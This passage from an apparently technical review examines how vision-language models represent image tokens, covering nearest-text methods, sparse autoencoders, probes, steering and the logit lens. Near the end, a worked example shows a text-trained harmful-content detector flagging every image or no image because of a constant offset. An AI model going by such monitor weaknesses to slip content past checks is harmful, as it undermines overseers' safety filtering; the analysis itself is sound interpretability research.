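Because LatentLens searches several layers at once, it can also show which stage of text processing an image token resembles. For image tokens at the input, most of the nearest neighbours came from the middle layers, typically 8 to 16, even though one might expect text from the first layers to be closest. With OLMo and SigLIP, the majority came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest text came from layer 16 whichever layer the image token was in. Krojer and colleagues call this the *Mid-Layer Leap* and also found it in all six released models, though in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4. The layer numbers are approximate because no text states were saved between layers 8 and 16 or between 16 and 24.

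Krojer and colleagues explain the leap by saying that the encoder has already added context to each patch vector, whereas a word needs several of the language model's layers to absorb its context. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for Google's PaliGemma-3B in *Process then Retrieve*. In the model's embedding table, the nearest neighbours of "car" were mostly spelling variants, while the nearest neighbours of an image token were patches showing similar things. This is weak support for the argument, because they searched for word neighbours only among words and patch neighbours only among patches, starting from a patch they chose by hand.

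### Sparse autoencoders put the match much later

Venhoff and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with their frozen CLIP and Gemma model. They applied Google's sparse autoencoders for Gemma, each trained on text states from one layer, to the image positions at every layer and measured the reconstruction error,

$$E_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i^{(\ell)}-\mathrm{SAE}_\ell\big(h_i^{(\ell)}\big)\big\rVert^2 ,$$

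where $N$ is the number of image tokens. They also measured the share of the SAE's features that were active. If a text SAE rebuilds an image token accurately from a few features, the token is made of much the same directions as text.

As a third measure, Venhoff and colleagues checked whether the active features related to the image. They discarded very common features, took the three strongest remaining in each image, and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions matched something in the image. As a baseline, they gave Gemma the relevant information as text. The error, the number of active features and the descriptions all converged around layer 18 of 26. They conclude that the encoder's output is misaligned with Gemma's early layers.

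Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the error and sparsity measurements on more models. Image tokens converged in late layers of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, but not at any layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

Kravets and colleagues then changed the connector's training so that it also minimised the SAE reconstruction error:

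$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_\ell(h^{(\ell)})-h^{(\ell)}\big\rVert^2 ,$$

where $M$ is a chosen set of layers. With this addition, image tokens matched the text SAEs from the first layers in all the language models, and the share of features whose descriptions fitted the image more than tripled on average. Benchmark scores fell slightly for the smallest Gemma and rose on most benchmarks for Llama. A linear connector can therefore place image tokens where early text features describe them, without much loss of performance, but ordinary training gives it no reason to do so. The match in descriptions is better evidence of this than the lower error, which a connector could also achieve by making the tokens shorter.

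### Can both results be right?

LatentLens finds relevant text near image tokens at the input, while the SAEs find little until layer 18. This may be because the two methods compare the tokens with text from different layers. An SAE trained on text at layer 2 has learned only the directions that text uses there. Suppose text at layer 2 uses only the direction (1, 0) and text at layer 10 uses only (0, 1). An SAE for layer 10 would perfectly reconstruct an image token at (0, 1), which is identical to layer-10 text, but the SAE for layer 2 has no feature for it and could not reconstruct any of it. If the token changed little between layers, the reconstruction error would stay high until the layer where text also used (0, 1).

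This explanation predicts convergence somewhat earlier than Venhoff and colleagues found it. The language models in the nine controlled combinations have 28 or 32 layers, so layers 8 to 16 fall between a quarter and just over half of the way through. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, that range is about layers 7 to 15. The Llama results are a bigger problem for the explanation. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens in Llama 3 resembled text from one fixed layer throughout, so the SAE error should have dropped near that layer, but Kravets and colleagues saw no convergence in Llama 3.1. Neither mismatch rules out the explanation, because the studies used different connectors and training data, and Krojer and colleagues did not test Gemma.

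A direct test would apply each layer's SAE to the image tokens at the input. If the explanation is right, a middle-layer SAE should reconstruct them best and give the most fitting descriptions. As a control, researchers could apply an early-layer SAE to ordinary middle-layer text, which should look as badly misaligned as image tokens do. Neither experiment appears to have been published. Venhoff and colleagues and Kravets and colleagues apply each SAE only to states from its own layer. Shanbhag and colleagues discuss both sets of findings and attribute the late integration to image tokens arriving with more meaning than text tokens, but their experiments use no SAEs.

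Token length could also produce much of the SAE result. The error $E_\ell$ grows with the square of a token's length, so if an SAE reconstructs two tokens with the same relative error but one is ten times as long, the longer one has a hundred times the $E_\ell$. A longer token can also activate more features, because a feature activates only when its input exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, inputs of 0.3, 0.5 and 2 activate one feature, but making the token ten times as long raises them to 3, 5 and 20, which activates all three.

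In the LatentLens experiments, some image tokens in Llama 3 and Qwen2 had lengths above 100,000, and Llama 3's longest were at the input. If the Llama model of Kravets and colleagues had similar tokens, length alone could explain why the error never converged. Dividing the error by $\lVert h\rVert^2$ would remove this effect. The description results are harder to explain by length, because lengthening a token does little to change the ranking of its strongest features. Length could still affect which features Venhoff and colleagues discarded as too common.

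LatentLens also requires less than an SAE does. It only needs relevant text to be closer to the image token than irrelevant text, whereas an SAE has to reconstruct the whole vector. At layer 16 in some of the models, the highest cosines clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4. At a cosine of 0.4, the text direction accounts for 16% of the image vector's squared length. If the other 84% had nothing in common with text, LatentLens could still return "tower" for a picture of a tower, while the SAE would fail to reconstruct most of the vector. Both results would then be correct at the same layer, even if the image tokens didn't resemble text from another layer.

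### Narrow cones

The idea that image tokens occupy their own region comes largely from Shukor and Cord's *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (2024). They attached image, video and audio encoders to frozen language models of about 7 billion parameters, mainly Vicuna. For each example, they averaged the image tokens into one vector and the text tokens into another, then compared these averages by cosine similarity at each layer. Averages from the same modality were very similar, but the similarity between image and text averages was only about 0.1 to 0.15. They describe this as two separate *narrow cones*, meaning that the vectors of each modality point in nearly the same direction and the two directions differ.

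Averaging makes cones look narrower than they are. Suppose each token is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and an individual vector of length 3 that is unrelated to the others. Two single tokens then have a cosine of 1/(1 + 9) = 0.10. In an average of 100 tokens, the individual parts mostly cancel, and their squared length falls from 9 to 0.09. Two such averages therefore have a cosine of 1/1.09 = 0.92 and appear to lie in a narrow cone, even though the tokens are spread widely. In an appendix, Shukor and Cord report that the narrow-cone effect is weaker when they take the median over individual tokens. After many experiments, Krojer and colleagues also came to doubt that the modalities occupy different narrow cones inside a language model. However, Jeong and Song report in *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs* that projected image features lie in low-dimensional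 cones in LLaVA, BLIP-2 and Kosmos-2.

Shukor and Cord found that image and text tokens match much more closely inside the layers than in the residual stream. Within a layer, the similarity between image and text averages reached 0.45 in the Vicuna models trained on single tasks and 0.58 in their LLaVA variant, and was highest just after attention. When they compared the best-matching pair of tokens instead of averages, similarity in the residual stream also rose with depth. They conclude that each layer moves the two cones slightly towards each other, but adds too little to the residual stream to bring them together.

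### Image tokens are longer and turn more slowly

In the same study, image tokens were longer than text tokens at every layer of the single-task models and in the early layers of the LLaVA variant. They also grew longer as the connector was trained. The difference also appears outside small research models. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) measured token lengths before and after the connector and found a large difference between image and text in every model it analysed. The connectors of KimiVL and GLM-4.1V shortened the image tokens considerably but did not close the gap. All the connectors except LLaVA-1.5's included normalisation layers, yet the lengths of their outputs differed between models by a factor of about ten.

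Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. In the longest tokens, all the coordinates were large, so the length did not come from a few extreme ones.

Krojer and colleagues, Shukor and Cord, and *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) all report that image tokens change little with depth, which their length may also explain. After a perpendicular update of length 1, a token of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to its old state, while a token of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.995. Krojer and colleagues attribute the slow change to image tokens arriving already processed, but long tokens would change direction slowly whatever they contained.

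Image tokens do not change slowly in every model, either. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the cosine between an image token and its own input fell from 0.96 to 0.10 over the layers. Comparing neighbouring layers can miss a change this large. Shanbhag and colleagues found high similarity between successive layers in PaliGemma, with a dip to about 0.91 in the later ones. But if the cosine were 0.97 at each of the 17 steps and the changes were unrelated to each other, the cosine between the first and last representations would be only $0.97^{17}\approx0.60$.

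Shanbhag and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence that image tokens stay the same across layers. They copied the image states from layers 2–4 of PaliGemma into layers 15–17, then did the same with text tokens, and measured how much the model's output changed using KL divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.20 for image tokens and 34.23 for text tokens.

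This comparison is unfair to text because the text positions include the last one, from which the model computes its answer. Overwriting that position with an early state would ruin the output in any model. The figure for images could also be low because the last layers no longer take much information from the image positions, so the contents of those positions hardly matter. Copying the states into the middle layers changed the output more (0.89), as expected if those layers take in more of the image. Inserting a different photograph's tokens into the last layers would distinguish the two explanations.

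### Measuring the modality gap

The *modality gap* is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. The term comes from research on CLIP and similar models, and *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) gives the usual formula. Applied to layer $\ell$ of a language model, it becomes

$$\Delta^{(\ell)}=\Big\lVert \frac1N\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}h_i^{(\ell)}-\frac1K\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{text}}h_j^{(\ell)}\Big\rVert ,$$

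with $N$ image tokens and $K$ text tokens. (Some papers use the term differently. In *TokenSwap* (2026), it is the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace words in a question.) Like the SAE error, this distance depends on length. If the average image vector has length 10 and the average text vector has length 1, the gap is at least 9 even if they point the same way, so a comparison between layers or models means little unless the vectors are first scaled to equal length.

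How the gap changes with depth seems to depend on how the image enters the model. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) projected the states at each layer onto three principal directions. When image tokens were part of the input sequence, image and text formed separate cones in the middle layers and then gradually merged. When the model received image features separately at each layer, image and text stayed apart throughout. Shukor and Cord also placed image tokens in the input, but their plots show image and text tokens apart at layer 24. The results may be compatible, since tokens that overlap in three dimensions can be well separated in the thousands of dimensions that the projection discards.

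*Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues mathematically that a model with separate encoders starts with a gap and keeps it at every later layer, while a model with one shared tokenizer has none. The proof assumes that the starting vectors are random rather than trained, and that each layer is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can enlarge distances only by a limited factor. Lipschitz continuity keeps a gap of zero at zero, but it does not by itself prevent a layer from closing an existing gap.

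A gap between image and text representations is not necessarily harmful. In the CLIP-style models studied in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, but accuracy did not follow the same pattern. The gap can still matter for a text-trained SAE, which must reconstruct any constant offset between image and text along with the rest of the representation.

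### Closeness and the model's behaviour

Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the words LatentLens returns affect the model's output. They tried removing interpretable or uninterpretable tokens to see which mattered more for captions, but some of the language models behaved strangely, and they considered the results too preliminary to publish. Without such a test, the resemblance to text could be a side effect that the language model does not use.

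More interpretable tokens may not be more useful. With Llama 3, LatentLens found 77% of DINOv2's tokens interpretable and 62% of SigLIP's, but the captions scored 4.5 out of 10 with DINOv2 and 7.0 with SigLIP. Shukor and Cord found that models with greater similarity between image and text tokens performed better and described fewer objects that were not in the image. However, they compared training checkpoints and variants of LLaVA-1.5, and training could raise both similarity and performance without one causing the other.

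A relevant neighbour at the input also doesn't guarantee one in later layers. After 1,000 of 12,000 training steps, 67% of the image tokens in the OLMo and CLIP model were interpretable in the first two layers tested, but only 17% were in the deeper ones. By step 6,000, about 75% were interpretable across the layers tested. Early in training, then, resembling a text state was not enough for a token to develop through the layers as text would.

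Closeness also does not imply that images and text share directions. Suppose the text states are (10, 1, 0) for "horse" and (10, −1, 0) for "cow", and the image tokens are (5, 0.2, 3) for a horse and (5, −0.2, −3) for a cow. Each image token has a cosine of about 0.86 with the correct word and 0.85 with the wrong one, so a nearest-neighbour method labels both correctly. But the difference between the words, (0, 2, 0), has a cosine of only 0.07 with the difference between the image tokens, (0, 0.4, 6). Subtracting the text difference from the horse image token gives (5, −1.8, 3), which is now nearest to the word "cow" but slightly further from the cow image token than before.

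## Reading image content with linear tools

LatentLens needs no labels, but it can only return content that some text token expresses. A linear probe is trained on labelled images, so it can also find concepts along directions that no text uses, which makes it the most direct test of linear readability. But the labels determine the probe's direction, and the language model may not use that direction.

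### Probing the average image token

Rajaram and colleagues tested readability in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT. For each photograph, they averaged the states at all $N$ image positions after a given layer and trained a linear classifier to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories:

$$\bar h^{(\ell)}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i^{(\ell)},\qquad \text{category}=\arg\max_c\,\big(w_c\cdot\bar h^{(\ell)}+b_c\big).$$

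They did this at layers throughout the language model and compared the probes' accuracy with that of several image models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The probes did about as well as classifiers trained directly on the vectors of encoders that learned without labels, such as DINO. The category of the main object therefore stays linearly readable as the image tokens pass through dozens of nonlinear layers.

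Much of this information probably comes from CLIP, which supplies LLaVA-NeXT's patch vectors and already separates ImageNet categories well. The residual stream carries those vectors forward, so a good score at layer 16 shows that the information is still present there, but not that the language model computed any of it.

Averaging over all positions also suits ImageNet, where most photographs show one large object. If a bird covers only 6 of 576 patches and shifts each of those tokens by $d$, the average shifts by only $d/96$, which ordinary background variation could hide. A probe for small objects should average over the object's own patches.

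### Steering with directions taken from images

Rajaram and colleagues built steering vectors from photographs to test whether the model uses such directions. They drew random pairs of ImageNet categories (50 pairs according to the main text, 200 according to the appendix), averaged the image-token states for each category and subtracted one average from the other. They then took a photograph from the first category and added a multiple of the difference to all its image tokens, at the same layer where they had computed the difference. The model answered nine questions about the photograph. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer for coherence and for how far it had moved towards the second category, and human raters largely agreed with these scores.

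Steering moved the answers towards the intended category and kept much of the original scene, as one would expect if the model represents a scene roughly as a sum. When steered moderately towards "pizza", the model described a chicken among leaves as a roast chicken on dried leaves, and when steered more strongly, as a pizza. Steered towards "backpack", it described two lions as two people in lion costumes and then as two people wearing backpacks. The scores may overstate the effect somewhat, because three of the nine questions named one or both of the categories.

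Steering worked best in the earlier layers. By the later layers, the model may already have copied the information it uses out of the image positions. The states may also have grown longer, so adding a vector of fixed length changes their direction less. Rajaram and colleagues tested the first explanation by setting the states at all image positions to zero at a single layer. Doing this in an early layer ruined the descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 of 32 had almost no effect on their coherence.

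However, the coherence score stays high even if the model loses the image and fluently describes the wrong scene. The experiment shows that the model can write coherent sentences without image tokens after layer 12, but details such as a small object's colour might still reach the answer after that layer. Researchers could settle this by inserting another photograph's tokens at each layer and checking which photograph the model describes. Without that test, a probe's success at layer 24 is weak evidence about the answer, since the model may no longer take anything from those positions.

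### Sparse autoencoders trained on images and text

A probe can only find concepts that someone has labelled. To look for others, Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on LLaVA-NeXT's states, one each at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. The training data mixed image and text tokens from a set of 1.2 million captioned images, and each example was the unaveraged state of one token. Each SAE has about 32,000 features, of which around five are active on a typical token.

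One way to check an SAE is to put its reconstructions back into the model. Replacing only the image tokens lowered accuracy slightly on three question-answering benchmarks, while replacing every token brought it close to chance. Rajaram and colleagues attribute the near-chance accuracy to the difference between captions, which made up most of the training data, and multiple-choice questions. The small drop from replacing image tokens is weaker evidence for the SAE than it looks, because one of the benchmarks is MMMU, where models can answer many questions without the image, and because from layer 12 onwards descriptions stayed coherent even when the image tokens were zeroed. The natural comparison is accuracy on the same benchmarks with the image tokens zeroed at the same layer.

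A second check uses the steering vectors. Rajaram and colleagues searched for a few features whose weighted sum points the same way as a given steering vector $s$. With $D$ the matrix of feature directions and $x$ the weights, they minimised

$$1-\cos(s,\,Dx)+\lambda\cdot(\text{expected number of features used}).$$

Fewer than 100 features gave a good match, and 20 reproduced most of the steering effect. Features with positive weights tended to activate on photographs of the target category, and those with negative weights on photographs of the original category. Random vectors needed many more features, but they are a weak baseline because both the steering vectors and the SAE's features lie in directions where the states vary a lot. The difference between the averages of two arbitrary sets of photographs would be a stronger baseline.

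Raters also described the images and the texts that activated each feature separately, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. The share of features that matched grew with depth, as it did for single neurons. With only 25 features per layer, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so only a large rise would be reliable. The rise also continues into layers where zeroing the image tokens barely affected the model's descriptions. Images and text could therefore come to share features in layers where the model no longer takes much from the image positions.

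Adversarial images show another limit. Rajaram and colleagues used gradient descent to find small pixel changes that made the model name a different category. If the answer depended mainly on category features, these features should have changed. Instead, hundreds of features changed, and those that changed most had no clear connection to either category. The attacks often failed when the question was reworded, so they may have exploited quirks of one prompt. Still, something other than the readable category features changed the answer.

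### The logit lens at image positions

The logit lens needs no training at all. Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, write it as the model's final computation, with output matrix $W_U$, but without the updates $F_i$ from later layers:

$$\text{final}=\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h^{(\ell)}+\sum_{i\ge\ell}F_i\Big)W_U,\qquad \text{lens}=\mathrm{Norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)W_U .$$

At a text position this is a reasonable shortcut, because the model is trained to predict the next word from the final state. The standard training loss does not score word predictions at image positions, so "horse" need not be the top-ranked word at a patch showing a horse.

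Two early studies nevertheless found that this happens: *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) and *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues, 2024). According to *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026), they showed that object names become readable at the matching patches, more so with depth, and that a missing name can be a sign that the model is about to invent an object. Jiang and colleagues mapped where in the image a word is readable by taking its highest probability over all layers.

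How well such maps work depends on training. In *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with an extra loss that raises the probability of a word such as "cat" at last-layer image tokens inside the cat's bounding box and lowers it outside. They then turned the resulting maps into outlines and measured how much these overlapped with hand-drawn ones.

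| | LLaVA-1.5: overlap (%) | LLaVA-1.5: GQA (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: overlap (%) | Qwen2.5-VL: GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.4 | 62.0 | 63.2 | 60.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 60.5 |
| Fine-tuning with lens loss | 67.8 | 62.1 | 71.2 | 60.7 |

In a related experiment, the extra loss roughly tripled the word's score inside the object's box relative to the image average, but accuracy on GQA's questions about scenes hardly changed. Image tokens can therefore become much easier to read without making general answers much better. This is partly because no later layer takes input from the last-layer states at image positions, so those states cannot affect the answer. For the same reason, a last-layer map shows where a word is readable but not which patches led to the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on questions about whether an object is present did rise, from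 90.0% with ordinary fine-tuning to 92.4% with the extra loss, but the cause must be changes that the training made in earlier layers.

### When the model gets a readable colour wrong

Veikherman and colleagues set out to measure how often a model answers incorrectly even though its image tokens contain the right answer. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B (also called LLaVA-NeXT) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. The models had to choose from a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

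Their probe, VELens, compares ranks in the logit lens. To test whether a car is yellow, it computes the share of other colour words that rank below "yellow" at each image token in the car's bounding box. It averages these shares over the box at each layer, and a logistic regression combines the layer averages to predict whether the property is present. Ranks have an advantage over raw probabilities because "yellow" may have a probability of just 0.0002 at a patch and still be far ahead of every other colour. The results below are areas under the ROC curve, meaning the chance that a property the object has will score higher than one it lacks.

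| Probe (LLaVA / Qwen) | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks at all layers | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.87 |
| Ordinary linear probe | 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.83 / 0.86 |
| Highest probability of the word | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.64 / 0.67 |

VELens matches or beats the ordinary probe, even though each rank comes from a projection of the same states. This is probably because VELens fits a few dozen parameters rather than thousands, so it needs fewer labelled examples.

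A second probe tests whether the model has located the object. Both probes gave a positive result in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that most errors occur because the models fail to use visual evidence they have encoded.

The figures can count the correct answer as present in the image tokens even when a wrong answer ranks higher. Suppose "green" ranks first and "red" second at the tokens for a red traffic light. "Red" then beats nine of the ten other colours, for a score of about 0.9, and the probe may well report red as present. But if the model answers "green", it has given the colour that ranks highest at its image tokens. Running the probe on the model's wrong answer as well would reveal such cases. Some errors also look like disagreements about labels. The researchers merged the data set's detailed labels into a few options, mapping "octagonal"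 to "triangular" and "off white" to "gray". A model that calls an octagonal sign "round" is therefore wrong only in the narrow sense that its answer doesn't match the merged label.

Veikherman and colleagues allow for mistakes by the probe with a lower bound. They add noise to the object's pixels, which makes the probe miss the evidence more often, and compute

$$\text{share of errors with evidence}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\text{misses on the original errors}}{\text{misses after adding noise}} .$$

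The bound is 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The LLaVA figure implies that the probe missed the evidence in about 69% of the noisy images, since $1-0.156/0.693=0.775$. The bound assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the probe reports "absent" at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as it does under noise. For example, a table's image tokens might favour "wood" because tables are usually wooden, even if the encoder never picked up this table's material. If the probe reported "absent" in only 40% of the cases where evidence was truly missing, the bound for LLaVA would fall to 61%.

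VELens also combines all layers, so its results can include evidence that appears too late for the model to use. In Qwen, evidence for colour rose sharply near the last layers, possibly after the model had stopped taking information from the image positions. The earlier states must have contained the colour in some form, since the image tokens had no other source for it, but perhaps not in a form the model could use.

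The most direct evidence comes from an intervention by Veikherman and colleagues, who multiplied the attention from the question's tokens to image tokens inside the object's box by about 7.4 before renormalising. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. It also made 4.7% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates supports their view that some errors come from unused evidence. But about three quarters of the errors with apparent evidence remained, so the intervention confirms this explanation for far fewer cases than the headline figure suggests.

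### Ordered labels that the answer leaves out

In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report larger gaps between probes and the models' answers. They asked four vision-language models to pick a digit for a person's age group, the severity of diabetic eye disease, the decade of a photograph or its aesthetic quality. They scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when a probe puts the images in exactly the right order.

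Their highest correlation, 0.938 for age, comes from the last position in the sequence, just before the model answers, under a detailed prompt that explains the scale. It therefore reflects text processing as well as image tokens. For the average image token under a neutral prompt, the best correlations in Gemma-4 were 0.887 for age, 0.794 for aesthetic quality, 0.430 for decade and 0.362 for eye disease. Decade and eye disease are thus much less readable from image tokens, at least after averaging, which could dilute the signal from small eye lesions because they would occupy only a few patches.

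The results for eye disease need checking. About 73% of the images show no disease, and with so many tied labels even a perfect ordering has a correlation of only about 0.77. Under the detailed prompt, probes at the last position already reached about 0.75 at layer 2 in three different models. Under the neutral prompt, the best layer reached no more than 0.365. It is hard to see how two layers could sort eye photographs almost perfectly under one prompt but poorly under another. Swapping the photographs and keeping everything else the same would show whether the probes depend on the image. On three of the four data sets, Li and colleagues also selected the correlation probes by their test scores, which inflates the results.

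The reported gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy is 16 to 77 percentage points. The largest gap is for eye disease in Gemma-4, where a probe scored 90.5% and the model 13.7%. Always answering "no disease" would score 73%, so the model's low score reflects poor use of the scale as much as unused evidence. That score also came from a short prompt. With a detailed prompt, the model scored 82.8%, which reduces the gap to about 8 points. Across all models and tasks, the gaps with the detailed prompt range from 4 to about 41 points. Even these comparisons somewhat favour the probes, which learned from labelled examples how often each label occurs and where the annotators draw the lines between labels. Using the same examples to fit a constant for each digit, and adding it to the model's score for that digit, would show how much of the gap is only miscalibration.

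Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the output matrix because only about 1% of the squared length of a probe's direction lies in the space spanned by the output vectors for the digits. But those five vectors span only 5 of 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 0.12% of its squared length there. Across their models and tasks, the measured share is three to nine times the share expected by chance, so the small share isn't evidence that the output matrix filters out this information in particular.

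They also tried steering the model along the probe's direction, which mostly worked much worse than using the probe's prediction. For eye disease in LLaVA-NeXT, the probe scored 84.0% and the steered model scored 18.9%. They see this as further evidence of a weak output stage, but it could also be that a good direction for reading a concept is a poor direction for changing it.

### From a successful probe to the model's computation

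Suppose a probe reads "horse" from the image tokens at layer 8, and a researcher concludes that the model answers "horse" because of the direction the probe found. That conclusion needs several premises, and the probe's accuracy supports only part of one of them.

| Premise | What to do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe has learned "horse" and not something that usually comes with it | Replace the horse in the picture with a cow and leave the field unchanged | The probe still reports a horse |
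| The model takes information from the image positions after layer 8 | Insert another photograph's tokens at layer 8 | The answer stays the same |
| The answer depends on the probe's direction | Remove each token's component along it, and compare with removing a random direction | The model still answers "horse", or both removals do equal damage |
| The direction matters at its normal strength | Exchange the component along it between a horse photograph and a cow photograph | The answers do not switch |

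Rajaram and colleagues' zeroing experiment tests the second premise, but only through its effect on coherence. Neo and colleagues provide better evidence. According to Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, they found that removing the tokens at an object's patches lowered performance considerably. This shows that the model relies on those tokens, but not which direction within them it uses.

Steering is weaker evidence for the third premise than it seems. Suppose each image token is $(c+e,\;c)$, where $c$ is 1 for a horse and 0 otherwise, and $e$ is noise. The best probe uses only the second coordinate. If the language model uses only the first, removing the second doesn't change its answers, even though the probe was perfect. But adding the difference between the average horse token and the average other token still steers the model, because that difference is $(1,1)$, which also changes the first coordinate.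 So a probe and a steering vector can both succeed even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction.

### Controls for a probe

Before any of these interventions, a researcher needs to know how to interpret the probe's accuracy. Training the probe on *random labels* tests how much it can learn by memorising. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can generally fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 images, so accuracy on a training set of that size means little.

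High accuracy on new images does not always show that a linear probe has found a direction for the property it was trained on. Suppose someone trains a probe for "can fly" on photographs from all 1,000 ImageNet categories. If the category averages are linearly independent, a linear probe can also separate 500 randomly chosen categories from the other 500, and it may do so on new photographs too, because it has learned which categories belong to each group. Evidence for a "can fly" direction therefore has to come from how much more accurate the probe is than probes trained on random groupings or, better, from its accuracy on categories that were absent from training.

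Probing an *untrained model* shows what the architecture provides by itself. If only the language model has random weights, a probe on its later layers might still do well, because the residual stream carries the encoder's vectors forward. Comparing this result with the trained model's isolates what the language model's training contributes. Using a random encoder isolates what the encoder's training contributes. Merullo and colleagues' probes did poorly in that case. Rajaram and colleagues report neither an untrained-model control nor one with random labels. This does little to weaken their finding that ImageNet categories are readable, but it leaves open whether the language model contributes to that readability.

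The third control is a *probe on the vision encoder alone*, trained on the same images and labels and with the same averaging. With a linear connector, probes on the input image tokens cannot do better than the best encoder probe, but probes after a nonlinear connector or at a later layer of the language model can. If a concept is hard to read from the encoder but easy to read at layer 10, the connector or the language model has made it linearly readable. If the encoder probe does just as well, the concept was already linearly readable before the language model received the image.

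## Whether directions found in text work on images

Researchers would save a lot of work if a steering vector or probe built on text also worked on images. This requires images and text to share directions, which is the strongest of the five claims. In the simplest case, an image state is a text state plus a constant.

### What a constant offset changes

Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the average text states for "horse" and "cow" at some layer. Suppose the average image states are $i_A=t_A+c$ and $i_B=t_B+c$, with the same $c$ for every concept. Then

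$$i_B-i_A=(t_B+c)-(t_A+c)=t_B-t_A .$$

The constant cancels, so the text steering vector is also the image steering vector. Adding it to the horse image's state gives $i_A+(t_B-t_A)=i_B$, the average state for a picture of a cow. The later layers then process this state as they would a picture of a cow, however nonlinear those layers are.

A probe does not have this protection. If it computes $w\cdot t+b$ on text, then on images it computes

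$$w\cdot(t+c)+b=(w\cdot t+b)+w\cdot c ,$$

so every image's score shifts by $w\cdot c$. Suppose a detector for harmful content has $w=(1,0)$ and $b=0$, and flags every score above 3. Harmless texts score between 0 and 2, and harmful texts between 4 and 6, so it makes no mistakes on text. All three offsets below have length 10.

| Offset $c$ | Shift $w\cdot c$ | Harmless images | Harmful images | Flagged |
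|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) | 0 | 0 to 2 | 4 to 6 | Harmful images only |
| (6, 8) | 6 | 6 to 8 | 10 to 12 | Every image |
| (−6, 8) | −6 | −6 to −4 | −2 to 0 | No image |

In all three rows, every harmful image scores higher than every harmless one, so the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on this ranking, is 1. Accuracy on an even mix of images, however, falls to 50% in the last two rows. Reporting only the area under the curve would hide this drop, while readers who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the direction means nothing for images.

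The shift can be large even if $c$ has no special relation to the probe. For a random $w$ of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions and an offset of length 100, the typical shift is $100/\sqrt{4096}\approx1.6$. Offsets of that length are plausible, since image tokens are often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens.

The remedy is to raise the threshold by $w\cdot c$, which a researcher can estimate as the average image score minus the average text score. This estimate is accurate only if both sets contain the same share of harmful examples. Suppose half of the texts are harmful, with an average score of 3 across all texts, but only 1% of the images are harmful. In the second row, the images then average 7.04, so the estimated shift is 4.04 instead of 6. The new threshold of 7.04 falls in the middle of the harmless images' scores and flags about half of those images.

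Real image states $i$ may also differ from text states $t$ by more than a constant. If $i=s\,t+c$ with a positive number $s$, the text direction is right, but the steering vector has to be $s$ times as long. If $i=Rt+c$ with a matrix $R$, the image difference $i_B-i_A$ is $R(t_B-t_A)$, which may point in a different direction from $t_B-t_A$.

### Object names as steering vectors

Rajaram and colleagues compared their image-derived steering vectors in LLaVA-NeXT with two kinds built from text. The first kind was the normalised difference between the output vocabulary vectors for the names of two ImageNet categories. For the second, they ran the names through the language model and used the states at the layer of interest. They added each vector to all the image tokens at a range of strengths. Both kinds of text vector moved the model's answers towards the target category no better than random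 vectors did, and the image-derived vectors did far better than either kind.

They suggest that text features become prominent at image positions only in later layers, when the model has mostly stopped using the image tokens. Other explanations are possible. An output vocabulary vector works like a probe on the model's final state, so there is little reason to expect it to work as a displacement in an earlier layer, even on text. The second kind of vector is a fairer test, but it appears to come from the category names alone, whereas the image vectors average over many photographs. The states for "pizza" and "backpack" differ in meaning, but also in spelling and perhaps in the number of tokens. Averaging over many sentences would remove much of the difference due to spelling and token count.

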